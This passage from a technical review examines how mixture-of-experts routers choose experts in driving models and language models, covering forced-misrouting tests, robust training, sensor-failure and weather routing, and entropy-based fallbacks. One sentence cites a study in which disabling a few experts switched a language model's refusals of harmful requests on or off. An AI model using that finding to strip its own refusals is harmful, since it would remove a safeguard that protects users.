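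Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, made a harsher change. In a language model with 32 experts per layer, they replaced the experts to which the router gave the highest probabilities for each token with experts from the middle of the ranking, apparently in all layers at once. The loss rose from 3.187 to 7.249, which left the model almost useless. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that probability fell from about 4% to 0.07% on a typical token.

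The two tests use different models and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But a network may well tolerate a mistake in one layer and still fail when many layers go wrong together. A distribution shift is likely to affect many layers, as the rewritten sentences in *MoE-RBench* did, so tolerance of a mistake in one layer isn't much reassurance.

### Training experts to be better substitutes

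Teng and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage. Their method, DRMoET, comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which tries to lower the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. The groups are usually fixed in advance, such as topics or kinds of weather. In DRMoET the groups are the experts. If $C(x)$ is the loss on token $x$ and $N$ the number of tokens in a batch, expert $i$ is responsible for the loss

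$$a_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\text{ sent to }i}p_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|\,C(x).$$

A token counts more heavily if the router gave the expert a high weight or the expert produced a large output. The method keeps a running average $\hat a$ of these losses in each layer and uses it to update a weight $\mu_i$ for each expert,

$$\mu\leftarrow\mathrm{softmax}(\mu+\eta\,\hat a),$$

and training then lowers the weighted sum $\sum_i\mu_i a_i$ over all layers. Experts with high losses receive more weight and therefore stronger corrections. The router still selects experts in the usual way, and no additional experts run.

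With this training, forced misrouting raised the loss from 3.182 to 7.071. The increase is 4.3% smaller than before, but the misrouted model is still almost useless. Average performance on seven benchmarks improved slightly, from 54.0% to 55.2% in the smaller model and from 66.3% to 67.7% in a larger one.

The update rule may explain why the effect on misrouting is so small. At $\eta=0.001$, the best setting for the smaller model, an expert whose running loss is one unit above average receives only about 0.1% more weight than the average expert. Unless the losses $a_i$ are in the hundreds, the method weights all experts almost equally and hardly concentrates on the worst.

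It did make the experts more alike in quality. The standard deviation of their losses fell by 8.6%, with almost no change in the mean. On text from benchmarks outside the training data, the gap between the best and worst experts narrowed by 7%, but the mean loss rose slightly, from 3.151 to 3.157. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't built a test with rare domains, the case that matters most for driving. The experts also became no less specialised. The statistical association between experts and subject areas rose by 12.9%, so experts can become better substitutes for one another without becoming identical.

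### Arbitrary divisions of work

Language models can also do well when tokens are assigned to experts arbitrarily. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021) replaces the learned router with a hash, a fixed rule that assigns each token to an expert. The word "brake" might always go to expert 7, whatever the sentence means. This method compared favourably with two leading methods of the time, Switch Transformers and BASE Layers. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) finds that quite different routing designs lead to language models of equal quality.

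These results show that many ways of dividing work among experts are about equally good when the division is chosen before training, but not that a wrong choice is harmless afterwards. If a hash sends the word "brake" to expert 7 throughout training, expert 7 learns to process it, while another expert may never have received it. Sending "brake" to that other expert after training could therefore cause errors.

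Routing tokens consistently may matter more than how they are divided among the experts. *Self-Routing* (2026) uses some of the numbers in a token's internal representation directly as the experts' scores, without training a router. The model was competitive with one that had a learned router even when the designers chose at random which numbers to use and then kept that choice fixed. Random routing did substantially worse. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* cites a result in which replacing a trained expert with a similar "buddy" expert caused a negligible loss of accuracy. But that method looks for experts with similar functions, so the result shows only that some experts can replace each other.

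A correct choice is also hard to define because a single expert in a language model can handle unrelated subjects. One expert that Lasy and colleagues examined handles both instructions in the programming language C and the names of herbs and spices. They argue that such combinations are efficient because the two subjects rarely occur together and so barely interfere. They also had a language model describe each expert in words, and the descriptions predicted the expert's use with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false predictions) of 0.49 in one model and 0.60 in another. Always predicting that the expert is active would score 0.26.

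If the experts in a driving model are similar, they don't follow human categories such as "overtaking", so comparing the router's choice with such a label is a poor test of the router. DriveMoE trains its experts with labels, so this objection applies less to it than to StateTransformer-2. But even an expert with many unrelated roles may be the only one that can perform each of them. Lasy and colleagues cite a study in which disabling a small set of experts reliably switched a language model's refusals of harmful requests on or off. Refusals are uncommon in ordinary text, and the other experts evidently couldn't substitute for the disabled ones.

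### The missing experiment in driving

No published driving study appears to have forced the wrong expert on individual scenes and measured how much worse the model drove. The closest experiments use the same experts for every scene. In ARTEMIS, any single expert does nearly as well as the learned router, but in D3-MoE, even the best fixed pair scores 12.1 points lower than the full model.

In the D3-MoE results, a wrong steering expert also lowers the score more on average than a wrong speed expert, perhaps because it quickly takes the car off the road. The score ranges from 59.16 to 76.09 when only the speed expert changes and the best steering expert is kept, and from 35.22 to 76.09 when only the steering expert changes and the best speed expert is kept. Feng and colleagues designed these experts to differ, so there was little reason to expect overlap. Using a fixed pair is also a milder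 test than choosing wrongly every time, because the pair is right in some scenes.

Experts are least interchangeable when they are of entirely different kinds. The overtaking system in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) combines a rule-based expert, a memory-based expert and one trained by reinforcement learning. Replacing the router with fixed equal weights made every measure worse, and removing the memory-based expert reduced the success rate to 74.5%, the lowest of any variant. The humanoid robot's poor results under random switching suggest the same, although that robot walks rather than drives.

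PrismAD shows how much the answer depends on the measure. Ding and colleagues switched off experts in a trained model without changing anything else:

| Active experts | Distance from recorded path | Plans with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 0.552 m | 0.064% |
| Interaction and geometry | 0.552 m | 0.054% |
| Interaction and intent | 0.553 m | 0.052% |
| All three | about 0.55 m | 0.042% |

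Judged by average distance, two of the three experts are redundant, but collisions are about one and a half times as frequent without them. Collision rates this low probably depend on a handful of plans, so the increase could be chance. However, a real increase could easily fail to show up in an average over ordinary driving.

### Rare scenes and the value of specialisation

The strongest reply to the redundancy argument is that it relies on averages over common inputs. Suppose only the braking expert can handle one scene in a thousand, and the router misses half of these scenes but is right in all others. If each miss adds 5 metres of error, the router's accuracy is 99.95% and its expected added error is $0.0005\times 5=0.0025$ metres, about a third of that of the harmless router that was wrong 35% of the time. It scores better on both measures even though it fails in half of the scenes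 that need the braking expert. Routing regret improves on accuracy because it accounts for the size of a mistake, but the average must be broken down by type of scene to be informative about safety.

A test that assigns experts at random has the same weakness. If every emergency in this example went to the wrong expert and all other scenes were unaffected, the average error would rise by only half a centimetre, so a benchmark of ordinary driving would make the experts look interchangeable.

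Redundancy also weakens the case for having specialised experts at all. The most that routing can gain over the best fixed expert is

$$\min_j\sum_x P(x)\,L_j(x)-\sum_x P(x)\min_i L_i(x),$$

which is exactly the average routing regret of using that fixed expert for every scene. If no wrong choice ever costs anything, this difference is zero, and a model without a router would drive just as well. Engineers can't claim both that separate experts make driving much better and that it makes no difference which one runs. They can claim that the experts overlap in ordinary scenes and differ in rare ones, but then the router's mistakes in rare scenes are the ones that do harm.

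Some overlap between experts may still be worthwhile. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) finds that a standard load-balancing penalty makes experts more redundant, mostly early in training, because many of them see similar tokens. In the *MoE-RBench* tests, a small penalty of this kind raised MoLM-350M's accuracy on unfamiliar data from 45.16% to 47.31%, which Chen and colleagues think happened because more experts became competent. A penalty ten times as large gave only 46.08%. Overlap also uses up capacity. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of experts in ARTEMIS from five to ten, its score fell by 1.5 points, which they attribute to limited training data and experts that duplicate each other's functions.

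## Whether the router finds the right expert in new places, vehicles and sensor conditions

Specialised experts help in an unfamiliar place only if one of them suits the place and the router selects it. In the Aichi test by Li and colleagues, the router did not select the more suitable Nagoya expert. Tests of *DeltaForge*, a system from NVIDIA and the University of Washington, help distinguish a wrong choice from the lack of a suitable expert. Its developers tested it on trucks, for which it had a suitable expert, and on a parking garage, for which it didn't.

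### Six driving domains in one model

Privacy rules may prevent companies from pooling their driving recordings, but companies that adapt the same driving model to their own vehicles and roads can still share the trained weights. *DeltaForge* combines these specialised versions into one mixture of experts. It starts from Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model with about 10 billion parameters, and trains five versions of it: for city driving in China, city driving in Japan, an all-terrain vehicle on forest trails, a car driving off-road, and trucks on European motorways. The unmodified model covers a sixth domain, the US and European driving it was originally trained on.

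Six complete models would take up 66 billion parameters. To save space, the developers store only how each version differs from the original. If $W_0$ is a weight matrix of the original model and $W_i$ the same matrix after training on domain $i$, the difference is $\Delta_i=W_i-W_0$. A singular value decomposition of all five differences together yields two matrices, $U$ and $V$, which contain the main directions in which the weights changed. Each domain then needs only a small core, $C_i=U^\top\Delta_iV$, with 256 rows and columns. When the router gives the experts weights $w_i$, the model uses the matrix

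$$\bar W=W_0+U\Big(\sum_i w_i\,C_i\Big)V^\top.$$

A core of zeros represents the original model, so the router can select it too. The whole system has 12.5 billion parameters, and a new domain adds only 42 million. Because the model mixes the experts' weights instead of their outputs, using two experts takes almost no more computation than using one.

The model has two routers, and each chooses one expert per clip. The scene router receives features of the camera image and a summary of the vehicle's recent speed, acceleration and curvature, and it selects the expert that interprets the scene. The dynamics router receives that interpretation and the same motion summary, and it selects the expert that generates the trajectory. In principle, the model could interpret a scene with the off-road expert and plan the path with the truck expert. Neither router receives the name of the domain, even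 in training.

### Labels from the experts' own errors

The routers learn from 200 clips per domain, about 1% of the training data. Every expert runs on every one of these clips, so training does measure how well the experts that the router left out would have done, which ordinary top-k training does not. For a scene expert, the error $e_i(x)$ is its loss in predicting the recorded trajectory as a series of tokens. For a dynamics expert, it is the average distance in metres between the trajectory it generates and the recorded path. The target probability for expert $i$ is

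$$q_i(x)=\frac{e^{-e_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-e_j(x)/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.3,$$

and training lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the targets and the router's probabilities $p_i$,

$$\sum_i q_i(x)\,\log\frac{q_i(x)}{p_i(x)},$$

which is zero when the two agree. Take a clip of a truck on a motorway, three dynamics experts with made-up errors, and two possible routers:

| Expert | Error | Target | Router A | Router B |
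|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway truck | 0.5 m | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Off-road car | 0.6 m | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| City driving in Japan | 2.0 m | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Router's loss | | | 0.39 | 1.59 |

Both routers rank the wrong expert first, but router A's choice adds 10 centimetres of error while router B's adds 1.5 metres, and B's loss is about four times as high. An ordinary label would mark the truck expert as correct and the other two as equally wrong, so these targets are closer to routing regret than DriveMoE's labels are.

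The targets depend only on the differences between the errors. If the three experts were wrong by 8.0, 8.1 and 9.5 metres, the targets would be the same, because an equal amount added to every error cancels out in the formula. A router trained on these targets can learn which expert is least bad, but not when all of them are unsuitable.

### Familiar domains

On test clips from the six domains, the scene router selects the matching expert 97% of the time. Its labels come from errors rather than domain names, so the matching expert probably has the lowest loss in nearly all of these clips. The dynamics router selects the matching expert only 40% of the time, compared with 17% for a random choice. Yet the mean minADE over five seconds, with six candidate trajectories, is 1.02 metres, only slightly worse than the 0.98 metres for six separate models. The error is 1.11 metres for a single model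 trained on data from all the domains and 2.96 metres for the original model.

The developers conclude that the dynamics experts are interchangeable, but the labels allow a narrower explanation. If two experts differ by three centimetres on a clip, their targets are 0.52 and 0.48, and another run could reverse the order because flow matching starts from random noise. The 40% may therefore come mostly from near-ties between good experts, which would make those experts interchangeable on those clips without meaning that any expert would do. Forcing the model to use the forest-trail dynamics expert for motorway trucks would test whether any expert would do.

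The small difference in the mean also hides larger ones between domains (minADE in metres):

| Domain | Separate model | One expert per clip | Two experts per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original US and European driving | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| City driving in China | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| City driving in Japan | 1.68 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Forest trails | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| Off-road car | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
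| European motorway truck | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

With one expert per clip, the error is 35% higher than the separate model's for the off-road car and 18% higher for the truck. This gap may come from the cores rather than the routing, because the cores preserve only part of what each version learned. Running two experts helps in the original domain, where the second adds relevant information, but hurts on Chinese streets and with trucks, where it dilutes the output of an expert that was already right.

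Finer routing increased the mean error, by 8.4% when the router chose an expert separately for every token and by 14.1% when it chose separately in every layer. The developers see this as confirmation that switching within a clip adds noise. But the experts were trained as complete models, and the labels measured their error over a whole clip, so the training gave the router no information about which expert suits a single token or layer. The result is good evidence for routing separately trained models once per clip, but weaker evidence about designs such as ARTEMIS, whose experts and router are trained together.

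### Trucks and garages outside the training data

The developers then tested the model on two datasets that none of its experts had been trained on. One contains long-haul trucks on American highways, and the other has greyscale images from an indoor parking garage. The table gives minADE in metres, and the last column is for a model trained on the dataset being tested.

| Unfamiliar data | Original model | *DeltaForge* | With a parking expert added | Trained on this data |
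|---|---|---|---|---|
| American highway trucks | 8.99 | 1.06 | – | 0.82 |
| Indoor garage | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.411 | 0.424 |

With one expert per clip, the router sends 90% of the American truck clips to the European truck expert, and the error falls by almost eight metres. This is probably the best evidence that a router can find a suitable expert for unfamiliar driving. The error on the other 10% of clips can't have been very large either. If it had matched the original model's average, those clips would have added 0.90 metres to the mean. The rest would then have needed an average error of just 0.18 metres to produce the reported mean, far less than the model trained on this data achieves. Either the choice of expert mattered little for these 10% or another expert handled them well.

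In the unfamiliar garage, the model was hardly better than the original. It improved only after the developers added an expert trained in a different underground garage, recorded with a fisheye camera. They computed a core for the new domain, adjusted it on that domain's 200 clips, generated new labels and retrained both routers. The error in the unfamiliar garage then fell to 0.411 metres, slightly below that of the model trained there. The average error in the six older domains rose by 1.5%.

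The garage result mainly shows that a router can't compensate for a missing expert. The added expert most likely explains the improvement, though the developers also retrained the routers and adjusted the older cores. The garage error is smaller than the highway error in metres but larger relative to the distance travelled. A car driving at 10 km/h in a garage would cover about 14 metres in five seconds, so an error of 0.525 metres is 3.8% of that distance. A truck at 80 km/h would cover 111 metres in the same time, so its error of 1.06 metres is about 1%. Half a metre can also matter more between concrete pillars than on an open lane.

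All of these tests are open-loop and score only the best of the six candidates. It is also unclear what the routers recognise. The datasets come from different vehicles, with different cameras mounted at different heights. The original domain uses four cameras and the other five use one. Speed alone probably distinguishes most motorway trucks from vehicles on forest trails. A router could therefore reach 97% by recognising the equipment or the usual speed, without responding to the road ahead. The American trucks don't rule this out, since they also have high cameras and drive fast. A harder test would put the truck on a forest track, where the vehicle suggests one expert and the surroundings another. The developers mention off-road trucking for construction sites in their introduction but don't test it.

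The same problem affects a test with text questions about driving scenes, which included no record of the vehicle's motion. The router sent 89% of the questions to the original model, and the answers were about as accurate as that model's own (73.8% against 73.2%). The missing motion data alone may have been enough for the router to distinguish these inputs, so the result does not necessarily show a sensible fallback to a general expert.

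### Unfamiliar cities

A new city is a harder test of recognition if the vehicle and its cameras stay the same. The nuScenes dataset allows such a test because it contains recordings from both Boston and Singapore. In *ExpertAD*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained driving models in one city and tested them in the other. They modified two existing models, UniAD and VAD, by adding a router that selects four of eight experts and a module that emphasises the most useful camera features. Each expert handles one kind of information, such as nearby road users, the map, the car's speed or the navigation command. The table gives the distance from the recorded path in metres, then the collision rate in per cent.

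| Training and test | UniAD | UniAD with ExpertAD | VAD | VAD with ExpertAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities in training and test | 1.03 / 0.31 | 0.89 / 0.24 | 1.21 / 0.43 | 1.10 / 0.34 |
| Boston, then Singapore | 1.26 / 0.29 | 1.24 / 0.24 | 1.41 / 0.38 | 1.38 / 0.36 |
| Singapore, then Boston | 1.24 / 0.66 | 1.08 / 0.57 | 1.38 / 0.75 | 1.33 / 0.69 |

The models with experts do better in every comparison, but their relative advantage is always smaller in the unfamiliar city. In VAD, for example, the experts reduce collisions by 21% when both cities are in the training data, but by only 5% when Singapore is new and 8% when Boston is new. Jiang and colleagues describe the results as strong generalisation to unseen cities, but these figures don't suggest that routing handles a change of city particularly well.

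The results also don't isolate the router's contribution. In familiar cities, Jiang and colleagues compared a version of UniAD that ran four selected experts with one that ran all eight. Selecting four reduced the distance from 1.02 to 0.89 metres and the collision rate from 0.29% to 0.24%. They didn't repeat this comparison in the unfamiliar cities or report which experts the router selected there, so the improvement there could come from the other module or from the experts themselves. The tests in new cities are also open-loop.

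In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, where the scenario types are familiar from training, the design raised UniAD's driving score from 44.62 to 55.49. The success rate for giving way rose from 10% to 20% in UniAD, stayed at 20% in VAD, and fell from 50% to 40% in a newer version of VAD. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such situations still need a rule-based fallback.

### Failed sensors

When a sensor fails, the expert the router should select is often obvious. If the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, stops working, an expert that relies on cameras should take over. The research on this covers systems that detect objects around the car, not systems that plan its path. Their usual score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed objects and false detections.

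In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) test their router against random and fixed choices in the same trained network, a comparison that most driving studies lack. One expert uses lidar measurements to place camera features on a map of the surroundings, and the other uses the cameras alone. The router gives the lidar-guided expert a weight between 0 and 1 and the camera-only expert the rest.

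| How the weight is set | Few lidar beams | No lidar | Lidar in front only | Lidar points missing on objects | No cameras | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 46.9 | 32.8 | 41.1 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 48.9 |
| Fixed rule using lidar point density | 45.3 | 29.4 | 37.0 | 54.2 | 59.4 | 45.1 |
| Camera expert only | 32.6 | 31.6 | 38.0 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 39.1 |
| Equal weights | 25.6 | 24.1 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 35.5 |
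| Random weights | 24.3 | 22.8 | 32.8 | 41.9 | 50.7 | 34.5 |
| Lidar-guided expert only | 0.1 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 25.3 | 61.2 | 19.4 |

The choice of weights matters here, since the router scores 14 points more than random weights. Picking the better of the two experts for each kind of failure would average only 41.3, so mixing them in suitable proportions works better than selecting one. However, a rule that only counts lidar points scores within four points of the router. The comparison also favours the router because the rest of the network adapted to the router's weights during training.

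When there is no lidar data, the router's average weight is about 0.49. The router's only input is a summary of the lidar features, which should be the same in every frame without lidar points, so its weight should stay close to that average. Equal weights should therefore score about the same as the router, but they score 24.1 and the router scores 32.8. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the size of the router's advantage remains uncertain.

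The training data must also include the sensor failures the model may face, because training with the cameras switched off evidently doesn't prepare it for losing lidar. Zhang and colleagues normally switch off the lidar in a quarter of training examples and the cameras in another quarter. When they switched off only the cameras during training, the score without lidar was 5.2 instead of 32.8.

Practice with a complete failure does seem to help with a partial one. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, built a detector called MoME with three experts, which use the cameras, the lidar or both. It starts with a fixed set of candidate objects and selects an expert separately for each one, using the sensor features around the candidate's position. In training, the router encountered only three situations: no lidar,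 no cameras, and both sensors intact. A label named the right expert for each. The table lists where the router sent the candidates in tests:

| Condition | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| No lidar | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| No cameras | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lidar covers the front 120° only | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Mud on the cameras | 81% | 15% | 4% |
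| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Snow | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Rain | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Night | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The router was not trained on lidar with a restricted view. When the lidar covered only 120 degrees, a third of the full circle, the router used both sensors for roughly a third of the candidates and switched to the cameras for most others. The score was 50.6, compared with 43.9 for CMT, the baseline detector without separate experts. This success depends on judging each position separately. With the router restricted to nearby features, the detector kept 80.5% of its normal score under sensor failures, compared with 74.1% without the restriction and 78.4% for CMT.

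### Fog, snow and darkness

MoME's router barely responds to weather. In fog, it uses both sensors for 99% of the candidates, more often than in normal conditions. MoME scores 67.9 in fog, against 66.3 for CMT, but switching away from a degraded sensor can't explain much of this difference. Park and colleagues suggest that the few candidates sent to the camera expert may be critical. A simpler explanation is that MoME is a slightly better detector overall, since it also leads by 0.9 points in normal conditions. Combining both sensors may well be the right choice in fog, but the results don't include each expert's score in bad weather, so we can't tell.

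In *CBDES MoE*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) base their case for weather routing mostly on expectation. Their detector has four experts, which are image-processing networks of different designs, and a router selects one for each image. They write that rainy scenes "may be routed" to transformer experts, and they credit the router with better adaptation to changing environments. For difficult conditions, they show only one example scene with rain and fog and one at night. They report no scores by weather and no figures on which expert handled which conditions.

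The measured results cover nuScenes as a whole. The mixture scores 65.6, compared with 64.0 for the best single network. Without load balancing, the mixture scores 63.4, below the single network, because the router relies heavily on one expert. These figures support using several networks with balanced training, but they don't show that the router recognises rain. A comparison with random selection is missing here too.

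*AW-MoE* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured weather routing directly. Its detector finds cars with lidar and radar and has one expert for each of seven kinds of weather. The paper compared a router that uses lidar and radar features with one that classifies the weather from a camera image. The table shows how often each router identified the weather correctly and the detector's resulting average precision for cars.

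| Weather | Lidar and radar router correct | Camera router correct | Precision with lidar and radar router | Precision with camera router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.9% | 99.8% | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Overcast | 12.0% | 100.0% | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| Fog | 51.9% | 97.3% | 11.4 | 95.3 |
| Rain | 76.7% | 99.0% | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Sleet | 57.6% | 97.1% | 29.1 | 72.9 |
| Light snow | 2.1% | 99.3% | 64.8 | 90.2 |
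| Heavy snow | 58.3% | 98.7% | 63.6 | 64.0 |

Under overcast skies, the lidar and radar router picks the wrong expert 88% of the time, yet precision drops by less than a point. In fog, it is wrong only about half of the time, but detection almost collapses. Overcast weather hardly affects lidar, so the expert for normal weather presumably works just as well, while the fog expert has learned to deal with measurements that the other experts handle badly. These results are strong evidence that a wrong choice does more harm in some conditions than in others, though Lin and colleagues don't say whether both routers used the same trained experts. If each router had its own set, poor routing in training may have weakened the experts as well.

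The results also show that the best sensor for choosing an expert need not be the best one for detecting objects. A hazy camera image is a very good sign of fog, even though it is poor for locating cars. When Lin and colleagues gave the detector itself camera features, precision hardly changed in fog and fell slightly in rain and snow.

Running the two most probable experts gives some protection when the weather is ambiguous. On clips that the camera router tends to misclassify, this raised precision from 53.3 to 55.8 under a stricter matching rule. Over all fog clips, however, it lowered precision from 85.7 to 81.5 under the same rule, because the router was nearly always right and adding the second expert only made the output worse.

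All seven kinds of weather were in the training data, so the camera router's 99% accuracy measures how well it recognises familiar conditions. There are also only about eight recordings for each kind of weather, 58 in total, so the router may partly be recognising particular roads or drives. The router's accuracy on rain and snow is little indication of how well the detector would work in a sandstorm, for which it has no expert.

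## Whether the router can tell that it is unsure

A car without a sandstorm expert can still behave safely if a warning makes it slow down or switch to a more cautious planner. Using the router's scores as that warning takes the least extra computation, because the model already produces them. Several designs treat probability spread over many experts as a sign of doubt, and respond by using a general expert, running more experts or averaging all of them. The scores help when a scene falls between two familiar kinds, but much less when it resembles nothing in the training data.

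### What router scores leave out

Softmax probabilities add up to one whatever the input. If the lane-following expert scores 5 and the yielding expert 4, lane following gets a probability of 73%. It also gets 73% if the scores are −5 and −6, although the scene now matches neither expert. Softmax keeps only the differences between the scores and discards how high they are, which might have revealed an unfamiliar scene.

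The differences can mislead too. Stretching the feature vector threefold triples every score of a linear router. A lead of 1 becomes a lead of 3, and the preference for lane following rises from 73% to 95%:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\approx 0.73,\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}}\approx 0.95.$$

The vector still points in the same direction, so there is no new evidence for lane following. Stronger contrast in the image might be enough to lengthen it. Many networks prevent this effect by rescaling the features to a standard length before the router, but training can also inflate the scores. With a label loss like DriveMoE's, a router that gives the right expert a probability of 73% has a loss of 0.31. Tripling its weight matrix lowers the loss to 0.05 without changing which expert it chooses. Training therefore favours ever larger scores as long as most choices are right.

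A router is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right in 95% of the scenes where it gives an expert a probability of 95%. Engineers can check this on held-out recordings and, if the router is too confident, divide all its scores by a constant. The correction is only reliable for scenes like those in the recordings.

### Ambiguous scenes and new ones

Routing entropy measures how evenly the router spreads its probability. Divided by its largest possible value, it is 0 if one of the $N$ experts gets everything and 1 if all get the same:

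$$U(x)=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i.$$

In the earlier example of someone stepping into the road, the probabilities were 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, which give a normalized entropy of 0.77. A system set to become cautious above 0.5 would have done so.

Entropy can also be high in familiar, harmless scenes. A pedestrian crossing has two skill labels in Bench2Drive, so a router trained on those labels may well split its probability between the two, and either expert may drive well. A dangerous scene can have low entropy. The country road blocked by a landslide probably does, because it looks so much like a clear one.

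### The general expert in GEMINUS

*GEMINUS*, from Tongji University, uses routing entropy to switch between specialists and a generalist. It plans four waypoints, half a second apart, from one front-camera image, the car's speed, the navigation command and a goal point. Five experts each train on the clips for one of Bench2Drive's five skills. A sixth, the global expert, trains on all 950 clips. The experts also learn to reproduce internal features of Think2Drive, the reinforcement-learning driver that recorded the clips.

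The router scores only the five scene experts and learns from scenario labels, much as DriveMoE's skill router does. One expert drives at a time:

$$y=\begin{cases}f_{\text{global}}(x) & \text{if } U(x)\ge 0.5,\\ f_{i^*}(x),\quad i^*=\arg\max_i p_i(x) & \text{if } U(x)<0.5.\end{cases}$$

With five experts, the rule gives these results:

| Router's probabilities | $U$ | Expert that drives |
|---|---|---|
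| 97% for one, the rest spread evenly | 0.11 | Scene expert |
| 50% each for two | 0.43 | Scene expert |
| 75% for one, the rest spread evenly | 0.56 | Global expert |
| One third each for three | 0.68 | Global expert |
| 20% each for all five | 1.00 | Global expert |

A perfect tie between two experts stays below the threshold, so when two experts are nearly tied, the system uses the one with the slightly higher probability. Yet a router that assigns 75% to one expert triggers the fallback. The rule responds more to probability spread over many experts than to a near tie between two, although the near tie may be more dangerous if one expert would brake and the other would not.

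On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the ablations gave these results:

| Version | Driving score | Success rate | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 60.73 | 30.91% | 68 |
| Five experts, ordinary router | 59.23 | 29.09% | 64 |
| Five experts, router trained with labels | 62.38 | 32.27% | 71 |
| Full *GEMINUS*, with fallback | 65.39 | 37.73% | 83 |

The full model scores higher than every other method in the paper's comparison, including DriveAdapter with six cameras (64.22). DriveMoE, which is not in that comparison, scores much higher, at 74.22. The mixture with an ordinary router drives slightly worse than a single expert, as D3-MoE did without its router targets. Adding labels makes it slightly better than the single expert. Adding the global expert and the entropy rule brings the largest gain, 12 routes.

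It is less clear how much of that gain comes from switching when the router is unsure, because the version without the fallback has no global expert, and training one on all the clips may also improve the image features that the experts share. A sweep of the threshold gives a cleaner comparison. At a threshold of 0 the global expert always drives, and at 1 it practically never does. The driving score rose to a peak at 0.5 and then fell, so switching beat both extremes within the same design. But the developers ran this sweep on the benchmark itself, so the reported score is the best of eleven settings. Chance alone would also give the number of successful routes a standard deviation of about seven if each route were an independent draw.

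### How many mistakes the fallback catches

The developers also report the router's accuracy and how often each expert was used on recorded validation clips. These figures are enough to calculate how often the global expert took over when the router's first choice was wrong, because every other mistake went to a wrong scene expert.

| Scenario | Router correct | Global expert used | Router's mistakes caught |
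|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 32.85% | 6.43% | 9% |
| Overtaking | 91.35% | 1.09% | 9% |
| Emergency braking | 54.03% | 10.52% | 19% |
| Giving way | 2.87% | 6.70% | 6% |
| Traffic signs | 90.45% | 6.04% | 9% |

The router is correct 68.06% of the time, and the global expert, which serves as the fallback, drives 6.29% of the time. The developers see a clear tendency for the fallback to run more often where the router is less accurate. This is true of emergency braking, but the fallback runs about as often in give-way scenes, where the router is almost always wrong, as in traffic-sign scenes, where it is usually right. In 91% of give-way inputs, the entropy stays below the threshold and the wrong scene expert drives. Most of these inputs (62% of all give-way inputs) go to the overtaking expert.

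The paper gives two reasons for the poor accuracy. Give-way clips make up only 3.2% of the data, and the front camera can't show a vehicle approaching from behind. The image presumably looks like an ordinary overtaking scene, so the unseen vehicle doesn't affect the entropy. Some of the mistakes in merging and emergency braking are less serious than they look because those clips overlap with the traffic-sign class, but the paper mentions no such overlap for giving way.

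It is odd that a fallback that catches so few mistakes adds 12 successful routes. The fallback may run more often in the closed-loop test, but the developers don't report how often the global expert drives there. They do show one closed-loop scene where the choice of expert clearly matters. The traffic-sign expert stops at a red light, while several other experts' paths lead straight through the junction.

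### Doubt in the experts' outputs

The experts' outputs may indicate uncertainty better than the router's weights do. In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a model that labels each pixel of a street image as road, car, sky or another class. They trained one expert on city images and the other on motorway images, then froze both and trained a router to weight them. For unfamiliar data, they used 1,421 images of ambiguous road type from the same dataset.

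Routing entropy was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar images. This is discouraging, because uncertainty should be easy to detect on a road between city and motorway when the router has one expert for each.

The entropy of the final pixel labels worked better. On the unfamiliar images, it was better calibrated than a plain average of the two experts by every measure except the largest single gap between confidence and accuracy. The plain average is a rather weak baseline, though, because each expert was trained on only one kind of road, while an ensemble normally consists of networks trained on the same data from different starting points.

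The entropy of a combined prediction has two parts, which Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, write as

$$H(\bar p)=\sum_i w_i\,H(p_i)+\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p).$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction of expert $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $\bar p$ is the weighted average. The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual experts, and the second is their disagreement. Suppose two equally weighted experts estimate the probability that the car will have to brake. If both estimate 50%, the entropy is 0.69 and none of it comes from disagreement. If one estimates 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is again 0.69, but 0.64 of it comes from disagreement. The first case could arise when a ball is lying near the kerb, and the second when at least one of the experts has misread the scene.

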